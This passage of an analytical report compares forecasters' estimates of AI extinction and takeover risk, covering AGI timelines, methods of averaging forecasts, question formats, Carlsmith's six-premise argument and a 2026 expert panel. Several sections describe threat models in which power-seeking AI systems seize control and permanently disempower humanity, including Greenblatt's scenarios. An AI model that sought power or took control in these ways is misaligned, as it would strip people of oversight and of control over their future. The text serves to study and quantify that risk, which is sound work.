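Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that actually happened, which suggests that their early timelines were too long. In the Forecasting Research Institute's breakdown by test, superforecasters gave 9.3% to the result that AI systems achieved on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, while experts gave it 21.4%. For MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in dozens of academic subjects, superforecasters gave 7.2% and experts 25%. For QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts, superforecasters gave 20.1% and experts 43.5%.

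The same superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so a general reluctance to believe in new technology doesn't explain why they underestimated AI progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50, and expected machines to remove about 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

Superforecasters have since become far less sceptical about when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters gave a median 80% chance that, before 2100, most members of the Institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median year for this, if it happens, is 2047. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047, slightly above the 35% or so implied by Samotsvety's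 2022 forecasts. The experts on the panel also gave 80%, with a median year of 2050.

The new definition is easier to meet than the Future Fund's. It requires commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It doesn't require robots that can do physical jobs such as plumbing. This change must explain some of the move from 13% for 2070 to about 40% for 2047, but probably not all of it.

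Answers to the Institute's repeated questions support this. In summer 2025 and spring 2026, panel members rated how important AI will be by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point scale for technologies. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The level superforecasters most often chose as most likely moved from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity.

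On one measure, the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, is 2028, while the experts' is 2030. They expected AI to manage tasks of about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos model could manage tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so even these forecasts were probably too cautious.

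The total-probability calculation shows roughly how shorter timelines would change the 0.225%. The table keeps the survey's 1% chance of extinction given AGI and 0.11% without it, and varies only the chance of AGI by 2070.

| Whose timeline | AGI by 2070 | Extinction by 2100 | Multiple of 0.225% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, follow-up survey | 13% | 0.225% | 1 |
| Good Judgment superforecasters, May 2023 | 40% | 0.47% | 2.1 |
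| Samotsvety, September 2022 | about 52% | 0.57% | 2.5 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | about 60% | 0.64% | 2.9 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | about 70% | 0.73% | 3.3 |

The Samotsvety figures assume that the chance of AGI grows evenly between the dates the group gave. The 60% for 2026 is also a rough estimate. The panel's experts put a quarter of the probability after 2065, and superforecasters, whose median is slightly earlier, probably had a similar spread. The definitions vary by row, so the bottom two rows are probably too high for AGI as the Future Fund defines it.

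Superforecasters who updated only their timelines to 2026 would therefore put extinction at a little over 0.6%. The tests they misjudged in 2022 measured how quickly AI systems improve, which bears on the chance of AGI. To come close to Samotsvety's figures, they would also have to raise their 1% and 3% estimates of the risk of extinction once AGI exists, and benchmark scores are much weaker evidence about that risk.

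## Matching how individual forecasts are combined

The tournament and Metaculus both report medians. Samotsvety's 25% estimate for a misaligned AI takeover is a geometric mean of odds, which Eli Lifland calculated after dropping the highest and lowest answers. The choice of method matters because forecasters within each group disagree widely.

### The geometric mean of odds

To calculate the geometric mean of odds for *n* forecasters, convert each probability to odds, multiply the odds together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back to a probability:

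$$o = \left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \times \frac{p_2}{1-p_2} \times \dots \times \frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n} \qquad\qquad p = \frac{o}{1+o}$$

In 2024, Samotsvety published six members' individual estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next ten: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of their odds is 0.108, which converts to a probability of 9.7%. Samotsvety's write-up calls this a geometric mean of probabilities, but that would be 8.7%, so the group must have used odds.

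The median of the six answers is 13% and the plain mean is 17.3%. The odds at 17.3% are about 1.9 times the odds at 9.7%. The table shows how each method's result changes when one forecaster gives a more extreme forecast. The trimmed column drops the highest and lowest answers before combining the rest, as Lifland did in 2022.

| Answers | Geometric mean of odds | Trimmed geometric mean of odds | Median | Plain mean |
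|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9.7% | 11.0% | 13% | 17.3% |
| The 1% becomes 0.01% | 4.8% | 11.0% | 13% | 17.2% |
| The 40% becomes 99% | 19.9% | 11.0% | 13% | 27.2% |

A single very low answer can halve the geometric mean of odds but barely change the plain mean, which is sensitive only to high answers.

The same choice comes up when one forecaster averages their own estimates. One of the six wrote, "I oscillate a bunch between 0.2% and 20%", and suggested taking a geometric average. The geometric mean of those two numbers is 2%, which is probably where the 2% in the list came from. Their plain mean is 10.1%, and using it instead would have raised the group's figure from 9.7% to 12.5%.

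### When most answers are tiny and a few are huge

The method of combining forecasts matters much more when answers are lopsided. After 44 people had answered lbiii's Metaculus question on whether AI will cut the human population below 5,000 by 2100, the median was 1.0% and the mean was 19.1%, which is 23 times the median in odds. If each forecast counted equally, the more worried half of the forecasters must have averaged about 37%. A group with eight people at 99% and 36 at 1% would have almost the same median and mean, and its geometric mean of odds would be about 5%.

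Metaculus displays the median forecast as its community prediction. That median was close to the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for AI extinction (a gap of 2.6). The mean of the Metaculus forecasts was close to Samotsvety's 25% estimate for AI takeover (a gap of 1.4).

The tournament's forecasts are also skewed. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) used the raw data to combine 163 forecasts of human extinction from AI, made by superforecasters and experts. He converted each to a yearly risk and found a mean of 0.12%, a median of 0.013% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.0055%. The highest of these three figures is 22 times the lowest. Over the 78 years to 2100, the median comes to 1.0% and the geometric mean of odds to 0.43%. The mean comes to at most 8.9%, because averaging yearly risks gives the most worried forecasters extra weight.

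Grilo had to leave out seven forecasts of exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters, because a single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. He thought that nobody can be infinitely confident of humanity's survival and that these people probably meant "astronomically low". Samotsvety's trimming removes only one answer at each end, so applying Samotsvety's method unchanged to the tournament's superforecasters would give an AI extinction risk of zero.

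### How far the method moves the comparison

If the three methods differ by the same proportions among superforecasters alone as in Grilo's mixed group, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% would correspond to a geometric mean of odds of about 0.16% and a plain mean of up to 3.4%.

Samotsvety didn't publish its eleven individual takeover answers, but they ranged from 3% to 91.5%. If the other nine were all 25%, the plain mean would be 29%, and some spread among them would probably raise it slightly. The table assumes a mean of 30% and a median close to the published 25%.

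| Method, for both groups | Superforecasters, AI extinction | Samotsvety, takeover | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | 25% | about 200 |
| Median | 0.38% | about 25% | about 87 |
| Plain mean | up to 3.4% | about 30% | 12 or more |

The aggregation method alone can therefore change the gap between the two groups' estimates by a factor of about 17. Nearly all of that change comes from the superforecasters, whose answers span many more orders of magnitude than Samotsvety's.

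The case for the plain mean is strongest when forecasters disagree because they have different views of how the world works. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who estimate an event's probability at 1% and 10%. If one of them is right and there is no way to tell which, the probability is the mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, which would be too low.

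The geometric mean of odds has a different advantage: it gives the same result whether new evidence is applied before or after the forecasts are combined. Suppose both experts see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Their forecasts rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, with an arithmetic mean of 30.9%. But averaging first and then applying the same evidence to the 5.5% gives 36.8%. With the geometric mean of odds, the answer is 25.1% in either order.

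Disagreement about AI looks more like the first situation, since tournament participants argued for months over the same evidence and hardly changed their views. That favours the mean in principle, but a few careless answers can dominate a mean if they are high, or a geometric mean if they are low. The median avoids both problems, so it is a sensible choice for a tournament in which some people answered zero.

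### Samotsvety's spread and subgroup

Lifland's trimming made little difference to Samotsvety's combined estimates. Restoring the excluded forecasts of 3% and 91.5% raises the takeover estimate from 25% to 27%. For existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, where individual forecasts ranged from 4% to 98%, undoing the trimming raises the estimate from 38% to 42%.

Any average lies between the lowest and highest answers, so no averaging method could bring Samotsvety's takeover forecast below its lowest individual answer, 3%. The odds at 3% are still 8 times the odds at the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, and 3% is slightly above their 2.13% for AI catastrophe.

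Lifland published the separate figures for the five less-engaged forecasters because he worried about in-group bias. Most of the five had barely encountered effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety, and one shared its aims but wasn't involved in it.

| Question | All eleven | The five less engaged | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | 25% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 2.1 |

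Using the 14% estimate would narrow the gap with the superforecasters' 2.13% from 15 to 7.5. The two rows are not independent evidence, because the same people answered both questions.

The five gave AGI by 2100 a slightly higher chance than the whole group did (77% against 73%), although they thought it less likely within 20 years (26% against 32%). They mainly disagreed with the rest of the group about how dangerous AGI would be. One explanation is that effective altruists absorb high estimates from one another. Another is that people who find the arguments for AI risk convincing are drawn to effective altruism, in which case the 25% might be no more biased than the 14%.

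Five people are too few to settle this, and if Lifland dropped the highest and lowest of their answers, as he did for the whole group, the 14% is based on only three. The range from 3% to 91.5% suggests that the standard deviation of the eleven answers is roughly 1.85 in log odds. If the members are treated as a random sample of similar forecasters, a margin of two standard errors runs from about 10% to 50% for all eleven, and from about 3% to 46% for the five.

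To produce the group's overall figure, the other six members must have averaged about 42%. A random split of eleven such forecasters into groups of five and six would produce a difference this large about one time in five, so the subgroup figures are weak evidence that effective altruism raised the group's forecast. Even the bottom of the wider range is slightly above the superforecasters' 2.13%.

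For this comparison, sampling error matters less than how Samotsvety recruited its members. The group took on people with strong forecasting records and some who knew existing members, so recruiting more people the same way would narrow the margins of error without making the group more representative.

### The best predictors of other people's answers

The tournament has a subgroup problem of its own. Its reciprocal scores, which measure how well each person predicted others' forecasts, single out a top fifth of each group. Hadshar gives their medians for 2100:

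| Group | People | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All superforecasters | 88 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 16 | 1.82% | 0.088% |
| All AI experts | 29 to 30 | 12% | 3% |
| Top fifth of experts | 5 | 3% | 0.24% |

The best-scoring fifths of experts and superforecasters agree much more closely than the full groups do. The gap between the top scorers is 1.7 for catastrophe and 2.7 for extinction, compared with 6.3 and 8.1 between the full groups. For 2050, the best-scoring experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%, below the 0.73% from superforecasters as a whole.

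The superforecasters' low estimates could come from understanding both sides of the argument. But the tournament team cautioned that superforecasters may score well partly because they know one another's opinions, which wouldn't make their views of AI more accurate.

The scores could also favour low forecasts because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Most superforecasters gave low numbers, so someone who gave a low number and expected other superforecasters to do the same would score well on that half of the task. Someone with a high forecast would have to set aside their own view to score equally well.

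The best experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring doesn't remove this worry. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a study in which his team divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500 and had them forecast short-run questions. One group had no incentive, another earned money for accuracy, and the last earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without one. This suggests that the incentive makes people try harder or think better, but it doesn't show that the people with the highest reciprocal scores are the most accurate, especially about 2100.

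Five experts are also too few to rely on heavily, since their median is just the third person's answer. The sixteen superforecasters are a better sample, and their catastrophe estimate is close to that of the other superforecasters. Replacing 2.13% with their 1.82% raises the odds ratio between Samotsvety's 25% and the superforecasters' estimate only from 15 to 18. Replacing 0.38% with 0.088% for extinction raises the ratio from 87 to about 380, so the decision to trust reciprocal scores matters far more for extinction.

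The pool of participants also changed during the tournament, as many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. In the first stage, when everyone forecast privately, the median probability of extinction caused by AI was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Karger doubts that the people who left would have changed their minds much, and suggests that persuasion or reassuring news about AI safety may have lowered the experts' median.

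### Percentages or "1 in X"

The answer format can matter even more than the method of averaging. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, about the same risks. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

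The organisers then asked the same sample again in a different format. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance. The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than 5%. The median for AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

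This design changed the format and the examples at the same time, so we can't tell from it which caused the drop. The examples probably caused much of it. When the organisers repeated the exercise without the smallest probabilities, several people chose the lowest number on offer, whatever it was. Karger thought they might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low.

Percentages have the opposite problem, because someone who means "unlikely" may pick a small whole number. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who was asked on a podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%.

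Examples can also raise a forecast. In the same interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than 1 in a million, but after he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

As of September 2024, the organisers had not tried the new format on superforecasters or experts, so nobody knows how much it would change their answers. Superforecasters are probably somewhat resistant to how questions are presented. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001% (1 in a million), so they were willing to give tiny percentages without prompting. The tournament's background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%, and the superforecasters still ended up more than ten times below that figure. The experts' 3% is close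 enough to 5% that the list may have influenced them.

Samotsvety's members also give very small probabilities. In 2024 one of them put the chance of an alien invasion killing a million people in a year at 0.00000025%, while the lowest answer for AI was 1%. So a reluctance to give such low numbers evidently doesn't explain their estimates of a few per cent for AI.

Superforecasters have built their records mostly on questions whose probabilities are far from 0%. Karger says most of the evidence on how to forecast comes from questions with true probabilities between 20% and 80%. The superforecasters who gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero were not thinking carefully about the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million.

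The public's median fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but even a much smaller effect on superforecasters would matter. If their median fell by a factor of ten, from 0.38% to 0.038%, the gap with Samotsvety's 25%, measured as a ratio of odds, would grow from 87 to almost 900. Their 2.13% estimate for catastrophe is probably less affected because it is closer to the probabilities they have practice with, which is another reason to prefer it for comparisons.

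Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov is leading an experiment on which question formats produce the most accurate forecasts of rare events, using questions with known answers, such as how often lightning kills people. In early results from a few hundred people, some formats did better than others. Rerunning the extinction questions with superforecasters in the best of those formats would show how much the 0.38% estimate depends on the tournament's question format.

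## Superforecasters' answers to broader and newer questions

If the superforecasters' estimates were low mainly because the tournament asked about mass death, they should give much higher estimates for outcomes that require fewer deaths or none. Their estimates would have to rise to about twelve times the 2.13% they gave for an AI catastrophe to match Samotsvety's 25% for a misaligned AI takeover. Three later projects help check this: a review of Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, a 2023 debate between people who disagreed strongly about AI risk, and a 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

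Superforecasters gave higher probabilities for broader outcomes, in one case about 60 times higher. But their closest equivalent to an AI takeover forecast is between 0.5% and 2.5% by 2070.

### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's report is about APS-AI, which is named for three conditions. The systems have to be advanced enough to beat the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They have to make plans and carry them out in pursuit of goals. They also have to be strategically aware, which means understanding how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans. Since power helps with almost any goal, a system whose goals differ from what its makers intended could have a reason to seek power and stop people from taking it back.

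Carlsmith broke the argument into six premises about the world by 2070. The probability of each assumes that all the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the six gives the chance of the whole story:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%$$

Good Judgment put the same premises to superforecasters as part of the project that also produced their 2023 AGI forecasts. The FTX Future Fund started the work, and after FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked, paid for it with a $231,000 contract. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of whom Good Judgment classed as AI experts, reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their probabilities independently. Other superforecasters then joined them to debate it on Good Judgment's platform, and the final medians date from May 2023. Samotsvety's members had discussed the same report,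 so both groups were judging the same argument.

| Premise | What has to be true by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | People can build APS-AI at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look worth deploying | 40% | 58% |
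| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion in total | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Multiplying their probabilities for the timelines, incentives and alignment premises gives a 42% chance that, by 2070, people will be able to build these systems, will want to, and will find safe ones much harder to make. Carlsmith's probabilities give 21%.

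The superforecasters disagreed with him about what would happen next, especially disempowerment, where his estimate is eight times theirs. His estimates for high-impact failures and catastrophe are 2.6 and 2.4 times theirs. If they had accepted his 40% for disempowerment and kept their other answers, the product of their estimates would have risen from 0.2% to 1.7%. Accepting his 95% for catastrophe as well would have raised it to 4%, close to his own result. So they found it plausible that AI systems would be hard to align and might do a trillion dollars' worth of damage, but thought it very unlikely that people would then permanently lose control.

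### An implied takeover forecast

The first five premises together describe an AI takeover, in which power-seeking AI permanently disempowers humanity. Samotsvety forecast almost exactly this event, which is defined without a minimum number of deaths. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for the five premises gives a 0.5% chance of such a takeover by 2070.

That product may be too low. When the superforecasters gave a single figure for all six premises together, their median was 1%, five times the 0.2% from multiplying. If the chance of existential catastrophe is 1%, and 40% of disempowerments would count as existential catastrophes, the chance of disempowerment is 2.5%.

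Samotsvety's 25% estimate covers the period to 2100. Scaling it by the group's own AGI timeline (about a 52% chance of AGI by 2070 and 73% by 2100) gives 18% by 2070. The superforecasters' estimates are 0.5% to 2.5%, a gap of between 8 and 41.

The answers the 21 reviewers gave independently in September 2022 are public, so each person's answers can be multiplied together before taking the median, which is better than multiplying the medians. For the twenty who gave a number for each of the first five premises, this gives a median takeover risk of about 0.2% by 2070. Only five of the twenty are above 1%, and the highest is 16%. Samotsvety's forecasters answered a question of their own in the same month, and their average was higher than any of these estimates.

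Knowing more about AI doesn't seem to have made much difference. The median estimate for disempowerment was 13.5% among the ten AI experts and 15% among the rest.

The debate on the platform may have mattered more. Between September and May, the median for disempowerment fell from 13.5% to 5%, while the median for timelines rose from 67.5% to 80% and the median for alignment difficulty rose from 50% to 58%. But the group also changed as more people joined, so the fall might not reflect anyone changing their mind.

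### Whether losing power is a catastrophe

The September answers on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, fall into two clusters. Of the twenty people who gave a number, nine put the chance at 95% or more and seven put it at 20% or less, including one at 0.1%. Medians are unstable when a group is split like this, and this one dropped from 76.5% in September to 40% in May.

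The split is mostly about values. Some reviewers presumably thought that people could live well under AI systems that had taken control, or that the systems might do something worthwhile with the future. Carlsmith sees this premise as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, and is less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

The split also affects comparisons with Samotsvety. A person who doesn't think disempowerment would be very bad will give a lower probability for existential catastrophe than for takeover. One reviewer's answers multiply to a 4% chance of takeover but only a 0.8% chance of existential catastrophe. Someone who saw only the 0.8% would think the reviewer more sceptical about AI systems taking control than they are.

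### The effect of splitting a question into steps

Good Judgment also asked the reviewers whether the six-step format had distorted their answers. Critics of such estimates call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Forecasters may forget that each step assumes the earlier ones, or avoid probabilities close to 100%, and either mistake makes the product of the six probabilities too low.

Some reviewers' answers on individual premises seem to conflict with their overall estimates. One reviewer's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%, but the same person gave 15% for all of them together. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, and that person's overall figure was 5%. Someone who notices such a conflict could also decide that the overall figure was wrong. In the 2023 debate, one sceptic worked through Carlsmith's questions, got about a hundredth of their existing forecast of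 0.2%, and cut that forecast to 0.1%.

Because the format of a question can affect the answer so much, the superforecasters' answer to a direct question is a useful check. Good Judgment asked them to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and to estimate the chance that loss of control over it would, by 2200, cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's potential. Their median in May 2023 was 6%. Samotsvety gave 38% for a similar outcome, existential catastrophe from AI given AGI by 2070. Samotsvety's odds are 9.6 times the superforecasters', or 4.7 times using the 23% from its five less-engaged members. In the tournament's follow-up survey, which asked only about extinction, superforecasters gave 3%, making Samotsvety's odds about 20 times theirs.

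Superforecasters' estimates were therefore twice as high for existential catastrophe (6%) as for extinction (3%). Even this difference may overstate the effect of the wording, because different superforecasters answered the two questions, and Good Judgment's group gave its final answers several months later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on distant questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people see less risk than he does. But he accepted that if higher estimates from superforecasters would have raised his own, lower ones had to reduce it at least a little. He also suggested that good forecasters' main advantage may be how they weigh arguments everybody knows, which may not show in what they write.

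### A debate between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who thought existential catastrophe from AI was very unlikely and 11 who were seriously worried about it. The organisers called this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, and the organisers expected them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

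The organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the groups does not show how far superforecasters and experts differ in general. A participant made a similar point online in response to a reader who had treated the sceptics as an unbiased sample of smart people. Comparing the sceptics' own answers to different questions is more useful.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two summarised each other's views. The sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said the reason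 was how governments and the public had reacted to AI.

| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 208 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 47 |
| Any of six bad outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 6.5 |
| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.6 |

Existential catastrophe here meant only human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. One sceptic worked out that an economic collapse on that scale would mean the death of at least 85% of people, and lowered their forecast.

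The sceptics' probability was about eight times higher, at 1%, when the outcome was reworded as the death of 60% of humanity. This was still below the 2.13% that superforecasters in general had given for the death of 10%.

The biggest increase came from a survey that a participant suggested. Its six bad outcomes were three kinds of extinction (through human misuse of AI, an AI system's intention, or accident), a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and two kinds of widespread misery. Misery meant that the median country's average life evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell below 4. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

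| Outcome by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 0.01% | 3% |
| Population falls below half, without extinction | 1% | 5% |
| Misery, mainly because people misuse AI | 4% | 2% |
| Misery, mainly from AI without human direction | 2.5% | 1% |

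Most of the sceptics' 7.6% comes from futures in which most people survive but live badly. They gave such futures a 6.5% chance, about twice the concerned group's 3%, so it would be wrong to say they expect AI to turn out well. The bad outcome they thought most likely was misuse of AI, for example by a government that builds a worldwide surveillance state.

A worldwide surveillance state under human control, however, is not a misaligned takeover. Without the two kinds of misuse, the sceptics' total is about 3.5%, and the odds implied by Samotsvety's 25% are about 9 times as high. Some of the 3.5% would also be accidents or the work of people using AI, rather than takeovers. But the figure leaves out takeovers in which most people survive and are reasonably content, which no survey question isolated.

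### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups came closest over the longest period. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of the six outcomes before 2100, 3% for the following century and 1% for 2200 to 3023. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20%. (These add up to about 40%, more than the sceptics' 30% for the whole thousand years, because medians of separate questions don't have to be consistent.)

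The sceptics' reasons had little to do with how soon AI would become capable. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that shapes the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three of the eleven sceptics said AI would never do so.

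They gave several reasons for the long delay. Some important tasks might need people for a long time yet, as has happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. They also gave a 20.4% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

Agreement about the next thousand years suggests that many superforecasters accept part of the case for worrying about AI but think the danger is much further off. This agreement does little to reconcile forecasts for 2100.

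### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected to the study's definition in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He thought it covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no reason for the economy to collapse if AI systems took over, and thought they would more likely expand it enormously and keep at least some people alive.

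Greenblatt described three scenarios that he counts as existential catastrophes because humanity loses control of its future. In the first, AI systems kill hundreds of millions or billions of people while seizing power, then leave the survivors a tiny fraction of the world's resources, which would still be enough to support a very large population. In the second, AI systems gain influence inside a powerful country and never reach a point where killing large numbers of people would help them. In the third, they win legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything. He accepted that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful versions are, and Good Judgment's reviewers had split over the same issue.

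The study's team replied that they had originally wanted a definition closer to Toby Ord's broader one, but after interviewing experts, they couldn't find satisfactory rules for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Their advisers on the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The team also pointed to the question about 60% of humanity dying, on which the two groups were still far apart, and to the question about AI displacing humans, which they had added partly to cover AI takeover.

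The question about deaths doesn't address Greenblatt's point, because several of his scenarios would kill nobody. The displacement question comes closer, but the team admitted that it would also count a future in which people willingly hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well. They welcomed his suggestion to ask in future whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to.

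Greenblatt's estimate can't apply to everyone in the study. If the definition covered only a quarter of the concerned group's risk, their 20% would imply a total risk of 80%, but no one in that group gave more than 55% by the end. The participant who gave 55% put another 10% on a takeover without extinction, so the definition covered most of the risk for that person.

It fits the sceptics better, because people who think it would be very hard to kill everyone should expect a larger share of takeovers to leave survivors. The 0.5% to 2.5% implied by Good Judgment's project is 4 to 21 times the sceptics' 0.12%, though some of that difference must come from how the organisers chose the sceptics. Multiplying the sceptics' 0.12% by four, as Greenblatt's estimate suggests, gives about 0.5%. The odds implied by Samotsvety's 25% would still be about 70 times as high.

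### The 2026 panel

The newest evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the same panel that gave the Institute's 2026 forecasts of AGI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. Superforecasters and members of the public also take part. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), for instance, had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

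The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarises the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold of 10% of people dying within five years, but this time assuming a particular speed of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

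| Median forecast of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022, no condition | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022, no condition | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The Institute's summary gives the experts' medians for this question but not the superforecasters', so it doesn't show whether the superforecasters' estimate has changed from 2.13%.

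Even assuming rapid progress, the LEAP experts gave 10% by 2100, slightly less than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave with no condition. The choice of experts could easily account for the difference, since many of the tournament's experts were already working on existential risk, while LEAP recruits from across industry, academia and policy. The lower figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts have become less worried since 2022.

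The speed of progress also matters to the experts. Their median estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, even though the scenarios describe only the state of AI in 2030 and slow progress until then leaves 70 years for AI to catch up. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed over whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

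The experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The Institute divided each expert's AI forecast by their forecast for all causes to get AI's share of the risk. The median share was 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Metaculus users, who don't have to assume any scenario, put AI's share at 25% to 28%, close to the experts' median for the slow scenario.

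### Smaller disasters

The Institute's summary does give the superforecasters' answer on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70%, the median expert at 62% and the median member of the public at 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave an even chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

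On this question, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts, with odds about 1.4 times as high. They evidently don't habitually give AI risks low probabilities. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

The threshold is very low, though. One plane crash can kill more than 50 people, and $100 billion is roughly 0.1% of the world's annual output. In 2022 the tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, which would take at least 16 million times as many deaths as the 50-death threshold.

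## How much disagreement remains after matching

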